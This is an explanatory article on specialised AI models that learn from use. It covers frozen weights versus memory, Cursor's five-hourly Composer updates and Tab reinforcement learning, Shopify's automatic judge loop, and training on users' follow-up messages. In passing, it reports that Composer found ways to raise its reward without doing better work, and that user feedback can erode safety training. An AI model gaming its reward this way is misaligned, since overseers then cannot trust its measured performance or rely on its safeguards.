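# Specialised AI models that keep learning from use: economics and safety

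## What does it mean for a deployed AI model to learn from use?

Most AI models are not changed by what users type after release. An AI system learns from use when its supplier changes it, or lets it change, based on its interactions with users. The change can be to the model itself or to notes that the system stores separately. A few suppliers now update the model itself several times a day. They do this mainly with specialised models, which have had further training for one kind of work, such as writing software or answering customers' questions. Their customers could instead buy a general model, the large, all-purpose kind sold by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

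### Weights, training and reward

A language model is a large network of simple units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the other. Together, the weights determine what the model does. They start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to bring the network's output closer to what the trainers want. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the network is trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. A checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights at one moment.

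Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on something narrower. It can use examples, such as ten thousand good replies to customers. It can also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't need good replies to copy. The model produces an answer, something scores it, and the training procedure shifts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This score, called the reward, may come from paid raters, from a program that checks whether code runs, or from what users do next. Sometimes a model finds a way to raise the reward that its designers did not want, which is called reward hacking. Developers also use fine-tuning for safety training, which makes a model refuse harmful requests and behave as they intend.

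### Why a correction usually teaches the model nothing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a model as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Once the developer freezes the model, its weights stay the same for as long as people use it. The developer may well gather users' feedback and train the next version on it, but that training happens elsewhere and later.

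A shop's customer-service assistant might tell people they have 60 days to ask for a refund when the shop cut the limit to 30 yesterday. If a member of staff corrects it, the assistant apologises and gives the right limit for the rest of that chat. But it tells the next customer 60 days again, because the correction was only text in the earlier conversation. Telling a model in a chat that it did well doesn't change its weights either, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. According to Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, someone at the business patches the instructions and closes the ticket, but the same class of mistake comes back, and the system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

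There are good reasons to freeze a deployed model's weights. Transformer notes that if every user reaction changed the weights, malicious users could soon make a model racist, and even well-meaning users would erode its original training over time. Testers also need a model that stays the same while they evaluate it.

### Four ways to adapt

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) treats a system's answer to an input *x* as a draw from a probability distribution p(· | *z*, *x*), where *z* is the system's internal state, made up of the conversation so far, any stored notes, and the weights. In a fully frozen system *z* never changes, so the same question has the same distribution of possible answers no matter who asks it or when. Ways of adapting differ in which part of *z* they change, and any of them can give the assistant the refund limit.

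| Way of adapting | What changes | How soon the new limit takes hold | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the current conversation | The text in front of the model | At once, for that chat only | End the chat |
| External memory | A stored note or document | At the next lookup | Edit or delete the note |
| Periodic retraining | The weights | Weeks or months | Restore the previous checkpoint |
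| Updates every few hours | The weights | Hours or days | Restore an older checkpoint and lose everything learned since |

The first way has more room than it used to. The context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, now reaches one or two million tokens in several products. Transformer equates two million tokens with about 25 novels. A supplier could paste in the whole policy manual, but the supplier would have to pay to process it again in every session, and models tend to use very long texts less accurately.

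External memory moves the manual into a store that the system searches before it answers, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. When ChatGPT brings up a user's name from an earlier chat, or Claude a detail about someone's work, the system has looked up a record and its weights haven't changed. In a newer variant, software from the startup Devotion AI Labs is designed to learn an organisation's habits and unwritten expertise, then refine prompts before they reach a general model, according to Tech.eu's *Devotion AI Labs emerges from stealth to rethink enterprise AI* (2026). Memory often stores what one user said and helps only that user, which is within-user learning. If the shop corrects the shared policy document because one customer exposed an error in it, every later customer benefits, which is across-user learning. Changing the weights can also produce either kind of learning.

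In periodic retraining, the supplier collects conversations, fine-tunes a new version of the model on them, tests it and replaces the old version. Datawizz (2026), which sells tools for this, gives customer support as an example. When staff edit a suggested reply, the edit counts as evidence of what they prefer, and a ticket that a customer reopens counts as a bad outcome. The new version must pass tests based on real traffic before it reaches customers, a requirement known as a release gate.

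Retraining is poorly suited to teaching a model the refund limit itself. Researchers at Georgia Tech trained existing models on invented events set between 2030 and 2035, Inc. Russia reports. With their method, Llama 3.1 gave 73.67% correct answers, compared with 63.32% for one of the best rival methods. But the updated models were sometimes worse at reproducing exact figures, such as the wind speed of a fictional hurricane, and an ordinary database search did better on these. The 30-day refund limit is also an exact figure. Retraining is more useful when nobody can write the lesson down, for instance in judging when a late refund is worth granting to keep a good customer.

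The best-documented case of the fourth way is Cursor, a coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired by July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours, using users' reactions to the current version as the reward. Nobody would have to tell a refund assistant trained this way about the new limit. Replies that promised 60 days would lead to corrections and reopened tickets, which would lower the reward for those replies, and after some number of updates the model would give fewer of them.

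Even in Cursor's case, the weights do not change during a conversation. Cursor trains a version, tests it and releases it, and that version stays fixed until the next one replaces it. This is the usual release cycle for a model, but it takes hours instead of months. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual reinforcement learning in deployed systems, proposes going further and treating checkpoints as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts". By contrast, *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, says that learning that changes a model's parameters requires version control and regression testing, which checks that old abilities still work.

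The disagreement matters to anyone who wants to undo a mistake, because a bad note in external memory can be removed with one deletion, while a bad lesson in the model's weights is much harder to remove. At one release every five hours, a supplier can produce 33 versions in a week. If the model learns a bad lesson on Monday and somebody notices on Sunday, restoring a checkpoint from before the error also discards six days of good lessons, and a supplier that kept no old checkpoints cannot restore anything. It would be better to remove only the bad lesson, but the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that nobody knows how to do this reliably.

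### Forgetting and drift

Changing a model's weights can make it lose earlier skills, a risk that changing its notes does not carry. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on addition problems involving the number one until it answered them all correctly, then began training it on problems involving two. After one round of the new problems, it could no longer answer the old ones properly. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It happens because a network spreads what it has learned over many shared weights, so adjusting them for a new task disturbs the old one. A refund assistant that trains for months only on refund disputes may get worse at warranty claims.

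Continual learning, in the strict sense, means repeatedly updating a model on new experience while keeping what it already knew. Snowflake's *Continuous Training in Machine Learning* distinguishes this from continuous training, an automated process that starts a new training run on a schedule or when accuracy falls. Vendors do not always keep the two terms distinct.

Engineers can partly prevent forgetting by mixing old examples in with the new, or by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small additional set on top. The second method, called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), works for modest changes but, according to Transformer, not for large new skills. There is direct evidence that continual learning can work outside chat. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models that help Bosch decide when machines need maintenance, across 25 product configurations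 over five years. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% relative to alternatives that included plain fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration. However, a language model has far more abilities to lose than these single-purpose models.

Drift, the broader term, is a change in a model's behaviour, over many updates, away from the version that the developer tested. A model can drift without losing anything. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational personality also made a model more inclined to mention goblins. That side effect came from one deliberate round of training, and a model that updates every few hours has many more chances to develop others like it. Updates change the same weights that hold the results of safety training, so drift can affect those results too, and tests run at release may no longer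 describe the deployed model.

A model that stays the same can become less accurate as the world changes. Engineers, confusingly, also call this drift. The assistant that still promises 60 days, for example, is wrong because it has not changed. Snowflake cites a study of 128 pairings of models with data sets in which performance declined over time in 91%.

### Small, specialised and cheap

Whether a model is small, specialised or cheap are separate questions. A model is small if it has few weights, specialised if it has had further training for one kind of work, and cheap if it costs little to run per task. Cursor's Composer model is specialised and fairly cheap, but not small. Cursor's *Composer* calls the first version a "large-scale model", and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* names the base of the later version as Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight,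 so anyone may download its weights and train them further. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 cost $0.44 per task on one index of coding tasks, against $4.14 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at its maximum setting. Comparing it with a rival's most expensive setting exaggerates Composer 2.5's advantage, but the gap is about ninefold, so it would probably still be cheaper than Opus 4.7 at a lower setting.

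Cognition, another maker of coding agents, also trained its SWE-2.1 model on a Moonshot base, according to a report listed on AIAIAI.FYI's *Models & labs*. Some models use a small base. Microsoft-Decision-1, for example, is built on Qwen 3.5-9B, which has roughly nine billion weights. Zvi Mowshowitz expressed surprise at that choice in *AI #190*.

### How common is it in December 2026?

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe adaptation within a conversation and through memory features as already in wide use, and changes to weights after deployment as a research topic. Every large developer makes its next version by periodic retraining, but Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count this as continual learning because each release is a separate decision by the developer.

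Updating a model's weights every few hours is still rare, but Cursor already does it, so describing the practice as "under research" is slightly inaccurate. Gradient Flow counts more than 20 startups whose core business involves some form of learning from use, and names customer support as one of the clearest early markets. That count includes systems that only store memories or revise their own instructions. Gradient Flow considers this group to be growing faster than systems that update weights, because its changes are cheap and easy to reverse.

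No leading laboratory is known to update the weights of its main assistant continuously from use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes models moving from research to internal use to public release, with a safety review before each step. Musk said the same month that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered reinforcement learning, with a limited rollout to follow (EconoTimes, *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*, 2026). Transformer describes Claude's weights as frozen on release.

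Google has come closest in public. On 27 October its researchers Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni presented a "sleep" method, in which a model periodically stops taking input, moves what it picked up during use into its long-term weights and rehearses on material it generates itself. Search Engine Journal's *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* treats the method as published research that may or may not reach a product. The laboratories disclose little about how often they replace model versions, so they could be updating models often without announcing it. Continuous updating, however, would be hard to reconcile with the staged reviews that OpenAI describes.

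Opinions differ on whether this restraint will last. In a small and admittedly low-effort survey of AI safety researchers, *Perspectives on continual learning*, five of seven put the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years below 50%. One respondent thought laboratories hold back because they cannot know what users will write, and so cannot control what the model would become. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, complains that the same laboratories are throwing away their most valuable data. These remarks raise separate questions about whether learning from use is profitable after a supplier pays to train and check each new version, and whether it is safe to give the public a model whose behaviour its users help to set.

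## How is everyday use turned into better weights?

For a supplier that updates a model's weights from use, the hard part is converting records of what people did with the model's output into a training signal. A programmer who deletes a suggested line has not explained why, and a merchant who closes a chat window may have got what she wanted or may have given up. Cursor has published accounts of two cycles of use and retraining, and Shopify, whose software runs online shops, has published one. Researchers have also tried to train models using what users type next, without assigning scores.

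### Code completion: a reward for each suggestion

Cursor Tab, Cursor's code completion feature, uses a small model to predict a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer can press Tab to accept the prediction. According to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), the model handles more than 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept or reject each suggestion they are shown, so Cursor gets feedback without having to ask for it.

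A wrong suggestion breaks a programmer's concentration, so the system also has to show nothing when a suggestion is likely to be bad. One solution is to filter suggestions with a second model, as GitHub Copilot, a rival product, did in 2022. Copilot's filter scored each suggestion using 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used reinforcement learning to train Tab itself not to produce bad suggestions.

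In the simplified version that Jain gives, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and silence earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the user would accept, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 0.25. Since showing nothing always earns 0, a model that maximises its average reward will show a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. To set a different threshold *t*, a designer can make the reward 1 − *t* for an acceptance and −*t* for a rejection, so that the expected reward is *p* − *t*. Cursor's real reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of the suggestion and on Tab's ability to jump to other places in the code.

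A reward only grades an outcome. To get from grades to new weights, Cursor uses the policy gradient, a standard method in reinforcement learning ("policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, here the Tab model). Write *s* for the situation, meaning the state of the user's code, *a* for the action, meaning a particular suggestion or silence, and θ for the weights. Then π(*a* | *s*, θ) is the probability that a model with those weights takes action *a* in situation *s*, *R*(*s*, *a*) is the reward, and the average reward *J*(θ) changes with the weights as follows:

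∇θ *J*(θ) = E[ ∇θ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*) ]

The symbol ∇θ stands for the direction in which moving the weights raises a quantity fastest, and E for an average over the situations users bring and the actions the model takes. For each suggestion that users saw, the training algorithm finds the change in the weights that would make it more likely, multiplies that change by the reward, and averages the results. A small step in the resulting direction raises the expected reward.

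Suppose Tab shows the same suggestion in 100 near-identical situations and users accept it ten times. The ten acceptances raise its probability with a total weight of 7.5, and the 90 rejections lower it with a total weight of 22.5, so the suggestion becomes rarer. With 40 acceptances, the totals would be 30 and 15, and it would become more common. Showing nothing has a reward of zero, so it is neither encouraged nor discouraged directly. Tab learns to do it indirectly, because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one and any probability a rejected suggestion loses goes to the alternatives, including showing nothing.

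The formula averages over the actions of the model being trained, so Cursor releases new checkpoints often. After an update, Tab makes slightly different suggestions, but the existing records describe how users responded to the old ones. Those records contain nothing about suggestions that only the new checkpoint would make, and too much about suggestions it now rarely makes. Engineers call data from the current checkpoint on-policy and data from any other model off-policy. To get on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new checkpoint to users and record how they respond. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

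The model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and almost the whole gain came from showing fewer bad suggestions. That helps users concentrate, but it is mainly evidence that Tab learned when not to make a suggestion, and only weak evidence that it got better at predicting code. Jain gives no absolute acceptance rate and no details of how Cursor compared the two models.

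It is also unclear how much of the gain depended on learning from live users. GitHub trained the equivalent model in Copilot on editing sessions from volunteers inside the company, then refined it by reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the grader. In an A/B test, where a company gives different versions to different users at the same time, GitHub's November 2025 release showed 24.5% fewer suggestions than the version in service and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. The two products started from different baselines, so these figures can't show which method is better. They do suggest that a completion model can become more selective without learning from live reactions. Cursor's loop may have the advantage of speed, since GitHub went through nearly thirty candidates over a summer before it found one that beat its May release.

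Acceptances and rejections also provide limited information, because a rejection does not show what the user wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that recovers this information from what the programmer writes next. The system records the code just before and just after the cursor, tracks the text between them as it changes, and treats whatever is there when the programmer moves on as the right answer to the original request. Another language model trims this text to a length that a programmer could check in seconds, and a verification step removes samples with faulty code or exposed passwords. The completion model then learns to produce the cleaned-up answer through ordinary supervised training. It also needs examples in which the right answer is to write nothing. With 50,000 examples, the best mix was one empty answer for every ten real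 ones, because a higher proportion made the model suggest code too rarely.

Over five months, acceptance among developers at Tencent Cloud rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside users, it was 37.55% with the new model, compared with 25.01% with a version trained on ordinary data. These gains are larger than Cursor's in one respect, because the model's share of all code also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company. However, the engineers kept improving their filters throughout the five months, so the rise reflects that work as well as the value of the data. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves in place may be a quick workaround that nobody should imitate.

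### Composer: a checkpoint every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, takes on whole tasks by reading files, running commands, editing code and answering questions, so no single keystroke shows whether it did well. Jackson and colleagues describe a training cycle that begins with billions of tokens of interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, uses them to adjust all the model's weights, and runs the adjusted model through test suites to check that it has not unexpectedly got worse. Releasing a checkpoint about every five hours keeps the data on-policy or nearly so.

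Composer gets most of its training in simulated coding environments, which reproduce a programmer's computer well but are poor at imitating the programmer. Learning from live users removes that mismatch but is inefficient. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks explains that a model in simulation can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so trainers can see which attempts went better. A real user asks once and sees one attempt. If it succeeds, the reason may be a good model or an easy task, and only a very large batch of requests averages out differences in task difficulty. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, adds that processors stand idle for long periods while Cursor waits for new user reactions.

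A company also cannot train a coding agent from scratch on live use, because users would abandon a bad one before it had learned anything. Cursor first trains an open-weight model further on code, then applies reinforcement learning in simulation, and trains on live use only when the model is good enough to sell. Dzhulgakov calls this last stage the "cherry on top", which fits the published gains. In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users spend waiting, fell by 10.3%.

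If programmers had previously kept 80 edits in every 100, a relative rise of 2.28% would take that to almost 82, or one more kept edit in every 55. If one reply in ten had drawn a dissatisfied message, a 3.13% fall would mean one fewer such message in about every 320 replies. Nobody would notice either change in a day's work, but they add up across a large customer base. They are also probably real, because a test starting from the same 80% rate would need somewhat over 7,000 edits in each group to detect the first change reliably, and Cursor has far more traffic than that. But Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, and they do not say how many five-hour updates it took to produce the gains.

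Effects of this size show that the loop can improve a product that is already good. They don't show that it can produce a new level of ability, or that the code itself improved, since a programmer may keep an edit that contains a bug. Kept edits and messages expressing dissatisfaction are close to the reactions that Cursor bases its rewards on, so we would expect these measures to improve if the training worked at all. Composer also found ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work, which makes any measure based on the same reactions harder to interpret.

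All these results predate SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, which it renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Shopify: an automatic judge and a daily run

Shopify has an agent that answers merchants' questions about their own shops, such as which products are about to sell out. The agent writes a database query, runs it and puts the result into plain language. In Shopify's training loop, merchants supply the questions and expose the failures. The reward comes from an automatic judge, a language model that scores each conversation, rather than from merchants' reactions.

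Shopify begins with a written rubric that covers completeness, execution, response quality and safety, and describes what each score means. Two product experts then apply it separately to 25 randomly chosen conversations, and the company compares their scores using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

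If the experts agree on 80% of conversations and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.6. Shopify treats a value around 0.2 as a sign that the rubric is ambiguous and needs rewriting. With only 25 conversations, an estimate of 0.6 could easily be off by 0.3 in either direction, so this check can't confirm that a rubric is good, though it can catch a very poor one.

The rubric becomes the judge's first prompt. Software then revises the prompt repeatedly, using the experts' scores and written reasons, until the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Shopify also runs the judge on past A/B tests to see whether it picks the version users preferred, and deliberately makes the agent worse in one respect to see whether the matching score falls. These checks are needed because every later step depends on the judge. Shopify's *Building production ready agentic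 systems* reports that judges for an earlier assistant missed some of the model's shortcuts, and that fixing this raised their average correlation, presumably with human scores, from 0.66 to 0.75, a level at which judges are useful but still make many mistakes.

Shopify first has a separate AI agent propose changes to the prompts, tools and surrounding code, without changing the weights. The agent keeps whatever raises the judge's score. When these changes stop helping, the company starts training a smaller model on repaired versions of conversations that the judge scored badly. To repair a conversation, several of the best general models each write a critique of what went wrong, and another model merges the critiques into one instruction. The system inserts this instruction just before the user's message and replays the conversation from there. If the judge passes the new version, it becomes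 training data. If not, human annotators correct it.

The smaller model first learns to imitate the repaired conversations, including the reasoning that led to each answer. It is then trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which it writes several answers to the same question, the judge scores them all, and training makes the best ones more likely. Cursor's live loop can't compare attempts this way, but Shopify can because its judge is automated, whereas a merchant would tire of reading several answers to every question.

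Every day, Shopify runs the repair process and retrains all the model's weights on both the new conversations and the ones it has already accumulated. Including the old conversations, a technique called replay, is meant to limit catastrophic forgetting. A change that damages an earlier skill raises the error on the old conversations, so training favours changes that suit both old and new. Replay protects only the skills that the stored conversations cover, and retraining costs more as they accumulate.

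Shopify says the resulting model is better than the general model it replaced and far cheaper to run. The company has published figures for cost and speed, but none for quality or for how much the model forgets from one day to the next. If the quality claim rests on the judge's scores, it is partly circular, because the model was trained to raise those scores. Results from A/B tests with merchants would be stronger evidence.

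### Learning from the user's next message

Cursor and Shopify both reduce an interaction to a score, which loses much of the information in it. A user who writes that a report is fine but should be half as long has said exactly what to change. Language models can usually act on such a message within the conversation, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to train the weights.

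Take a conversation *x*, the model's reply *y*, and the user's next message *o*. After the fact, the trainers run the model over its own reply a second time, with *o* added to the prompt as a message from the future. For each token *yᵢ* of the reply they calculate

*Aᵢ* = log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*, *y₁*…*yᵢ₋₁*) − log π(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y₁*…*yᵢ₋₁*)

The first term is the log-probability of the token when the model can see the user's reaction, and the second is its log-probability when the model cannot. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no, the model answers "yes" but adds a sentence of explanation, and the user objects. When the model can see the objection, "yes" remains likely but the explanation becomes unlikely. If the probability of a word in the explanation drops from 50% to 5%, *A* is log 0.1, or about −2.3, and training makes that word less likely in similar conversations.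 *A* replaces the reward in the policy gradient formula, except that each token gets its own value. Training one model to imitate another is called distillation, and this method is called self-distillation because the model learns to imitate the predictions it makes when it can see the user's reaction.

The researchers tested the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between GPT models and people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. They used a subset selected for user messages that contained some sort of feedback. Its 14,000 conversations with at least one follow-up yielded about 50,000 sets of context, reply and reaction. The researchers trained four small open-weight models on these data and tested them on three benchmarks, with the results shown below. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, IFEval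 checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and the hard prompts in ArenaHard-v2 consist of mathematics and coding.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

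These changes are small, apart from Qwen3-4B's jump on AlpacaEval. IFEval has about 540 prompts, so a gain of 0.2 points is one more correct answer. But the direction is consistent, even though the data were poorly suited to these models because other, older models had written the replies. When Qwen3-4B was trained to imitate those replies, its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, so the useful information must have come from the users' reactions.

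Curation helped too. Trained on a random sample of WildChat of the same size, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval instead of 2.6, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Using raw data did fairly little harm, partly because irrelevant messages have little effect on training. If someone asks for an email and then for the product of 27 and 4, the second request hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so *A* stays near zero.

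The same method can adapt a model to one person. In a test with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries, judges preferred the adapted Qwen3-4B to the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions, and in more than 95% after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. In another test, the model learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones. But another language model both simulated the user and judged the results, and real people are unlikely to be as consistent. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish honest reactions from attempts to corrupt the model.

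Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had less success with similar data. They had a stronger model rewrite replies to address users' complaints, then trained on the rewrites. This helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones taken from real use. The two studies differ in models, benchmarks and method, so they don't directly contradict each other, but together they make it doubtful that follow-up messages will improve every model on every task.

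### Writing the lesson down first

A model can also draw general lessons from its experience before it trains on them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a two-stage loop that does this. First, a model reads records of its own attempts at a task and writes down rules and strategies that might help next time. A frozen copy of the model with these notes in its prompt then acts as the teacher, and the model, without the notes, trains to match the teacher's word probabilities. The improved model attempts the task again and produces better records for the next round. The loop needs no reward, only text that describes what happened.

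The tests used two simple games whose rules the model had to discover. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a three-by-three grid with two holes, and in Sokoban, it pushes a box onto a target. In one round of Sokoban, a model with four billion weights had an initial pass rate of 7.5%, which rose to 18.2% with its written lessons in the prompt and 21.4% after training had moved them into the weights. Raw records of play helped much less, with pass rates of 10.9% in the prompt and 7.8% after training. On Frozen Lake, a smaller model rose from 7.3% to 23.8% with its lessons in the prompt and 31.1% after training. Lessons from a larger model helped it less than its own did, perhaps because they described strategies it could not carry out.

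The training stage also affects how much the model forgets. The researchers compared their method, which trains the model on answers it has written itself, with training it on the teacher's answers. Their method kept the model's ability to follow unrelated instructions close to its starting level, while training on the teacher's answers steadily eroded it. On-policy data, which Cursor needs for mathematical reasons, may therefore also protect old skills without a growing store of old examples. But this is one comparison on one small model. The games also involve no users, and they show clearly whether a move was legal and whether the player fell into a hole. The loop's performance on tasks without such explicit feedback remains unknown.

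Other work supports the idea of analysing experience before training on it. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) trains agents with a teacher that sees what happened next, the final outcome and a written diagnosis of the step. Results were 4.5 points worse when the teacher saw only what happened next, but only 1.0 point worse when it saw only the diagnosis. Shopify's merged critiques play a similar role to the diagnosis. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes inserting a short hint at the point where its agent went wrong, such as a list of the available tools after it had called one that did not exist, and training the model towards what it would have done with the hint. One bad call among hundreds barely changes the final reward for a long task, so that reward alone does little to correct the mistake. The hints came from Cursor's training process,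 so this shows that the technique works in a commercial product, but not that users' messages would work as well.

### Plentiful, prompt or reliable

No signal in these loops is plentiful, prompt and reliable all at once.

| Signal | How plentiful | Delay | Main source of noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting or rejecting a completion (Cursor Tab) | Over 400 million requests a day | Seconds | Users may accept code that is wrong |
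| Code the user finally keeps (Echo) | About 2.7 million requests a day | Minutes to hours | Workarounds and unrelated later edits |
| Reactions to an agent's work (Composer) | Billions of tokens per update, one attempt per request | Up to an hour | Easy and hard tasks look alike |
| An automatic judge's score (Shopify) | As many as the supplier pays for | As soon as the judge runs | Errors in the rubric or the judge |
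| The user's next message (WildChat) | A minority of messages, by a strict count | The next turn | Changes of subject, unfair complaints |
| Text from a game (Online Experiential Learning) | Every move | Immediate | Very little |

Estimates of how often users give feedback in conversation vary widely. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 82% expressed no view of the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. Liu and colleagues read 34 WildChat conversations closely and found feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages and in 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions, because Liu and colleagues also count rephrased requests and requests for missing information as negative feedback. Praise is rare in both studies, so a model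 that learns from conversation learns mainly from negative feedback.

Some complaints are unjustified, and even a few of these can do a lot of damage. Peng and colleagues trained a reward model, a network that predicts how satisfied a user will be, on 186,000 reactions. When cleaning the data, they checked for complaints about justified refusals and corrected only about 572 cases. Without that check, the smaller of their two reward models recognised a justified refusal as the better answer in 28.5% of test cases, compared with 90.4% with it. Praise can also mislead, as Liu and colleagues found when users congratulated a model for answering requests it should have refused. A supplier can't rely on collecting more feedback to cancel out these errors, because they all favour answering requests that should be refused.

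More data does help with random noise, and so does more varied data. Peng and colleagues got better reward models when the same amount of conversation data came from ten times as many users. This favours suppliers with many customers, at least for lessons that apply to all of them. Cursor's Tab has about 150 times the traffic of Tencent's completion tool, which may explain why Cursor can learn from acceptances and rejections alone, while Tencent works harder to extract more from each example.

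Delay is likely to matter more as agents take on longer tasks. Users now react to Composer's proposed edits within about an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours before they return to the user. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, since the user would be judging a finished job. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano says that Cursor is still trying to shorten its update cycle but expects to have to lengthen it again as tasks get longer.

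## Do the weights have to change, or is memory enough?

Cursor's and Shopify's training loops both produce new weights. A supplier could instead store the lessons as notes. Notes are cheaper to change, and a person can read them. Researchers disagree about whether notes are enough, especially for jobs that take a person months to learn.

Suppose the shop keeps its refund assistant for six months. Its staff follow unwritten rules as well as the written policy. For example, they waive the 30-day limit for wholesale buyers in January, and they can usually tell when a late refund will keep a good customer. A new employee learns this in about six months. In that time, at 200 conversations a day and about 1,000 tokens each, the assistant will have processed 36 million tokens of evidence. Should those lessons go into its weights?

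### Patel's case for the weights

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026 that the weights should change. He says the leading laboratories are betting that a model trained on enough simulated tasks with checkable results will become able to learn any job within a single session. He doubts this because such training needs tasks that are "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of the model can attempt them from the same starting point. Coding is grindable, but buying something on Amazon's live site isn't, because Amazon would block a thousand agents practising the same checkout. Patel thinks this is one reason AI has improved faster at coding than at operating ordinary software. Engineers can build a replica of a website, but not of an election, a court case or the early years of a business. Each of these happens once, the result may take years, and nobody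 can rerun it to see which decision mattered.

He also argues that the most useful information appears only in deployment, when a model is used in real organisations and makes real mistakes. He estimates that 30–50% of a laboratory's computing power goes into serving users, and that almost none of that work improves the model.

Both points apply to the shop. Nobody can simulate whether a wholesale buyer who is refused a refund in January will come back in June, so the assistant has to learn from real customers. But it could learn by writing notes. Patel therefore needs a further argument for putting the lessons in the weights, which is that a context can't keep growing as the system learns from more and more users.

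He is right about the cost of keeping everything. While a model works, it stores intermediate results for each token in its context, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. For each token, the cache takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

where the 2 is there because each entry has two parts, a key and a value. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers and eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 0.33 megabytes per token. The model's weights take up 140 gigabytes, so the cache outgrows them at about 430,000 tokens. The shop's full history would need almost 12 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but the cache still grows with the length of the text. O'Neill and Partridge (2026), in *Continual learning and the post monolith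 AI era*, conclude from this growth that knowledge has to move into the weights. Their employer, Baseten, is a vendor with a commercial interest in the question.

However, the objection to growing contexts is much weaker if the assistant keeps short notes instead of raw records. It could condense six months of history into 500 rules of 60 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens in total, and look up the ten that seem relevant to each customer.

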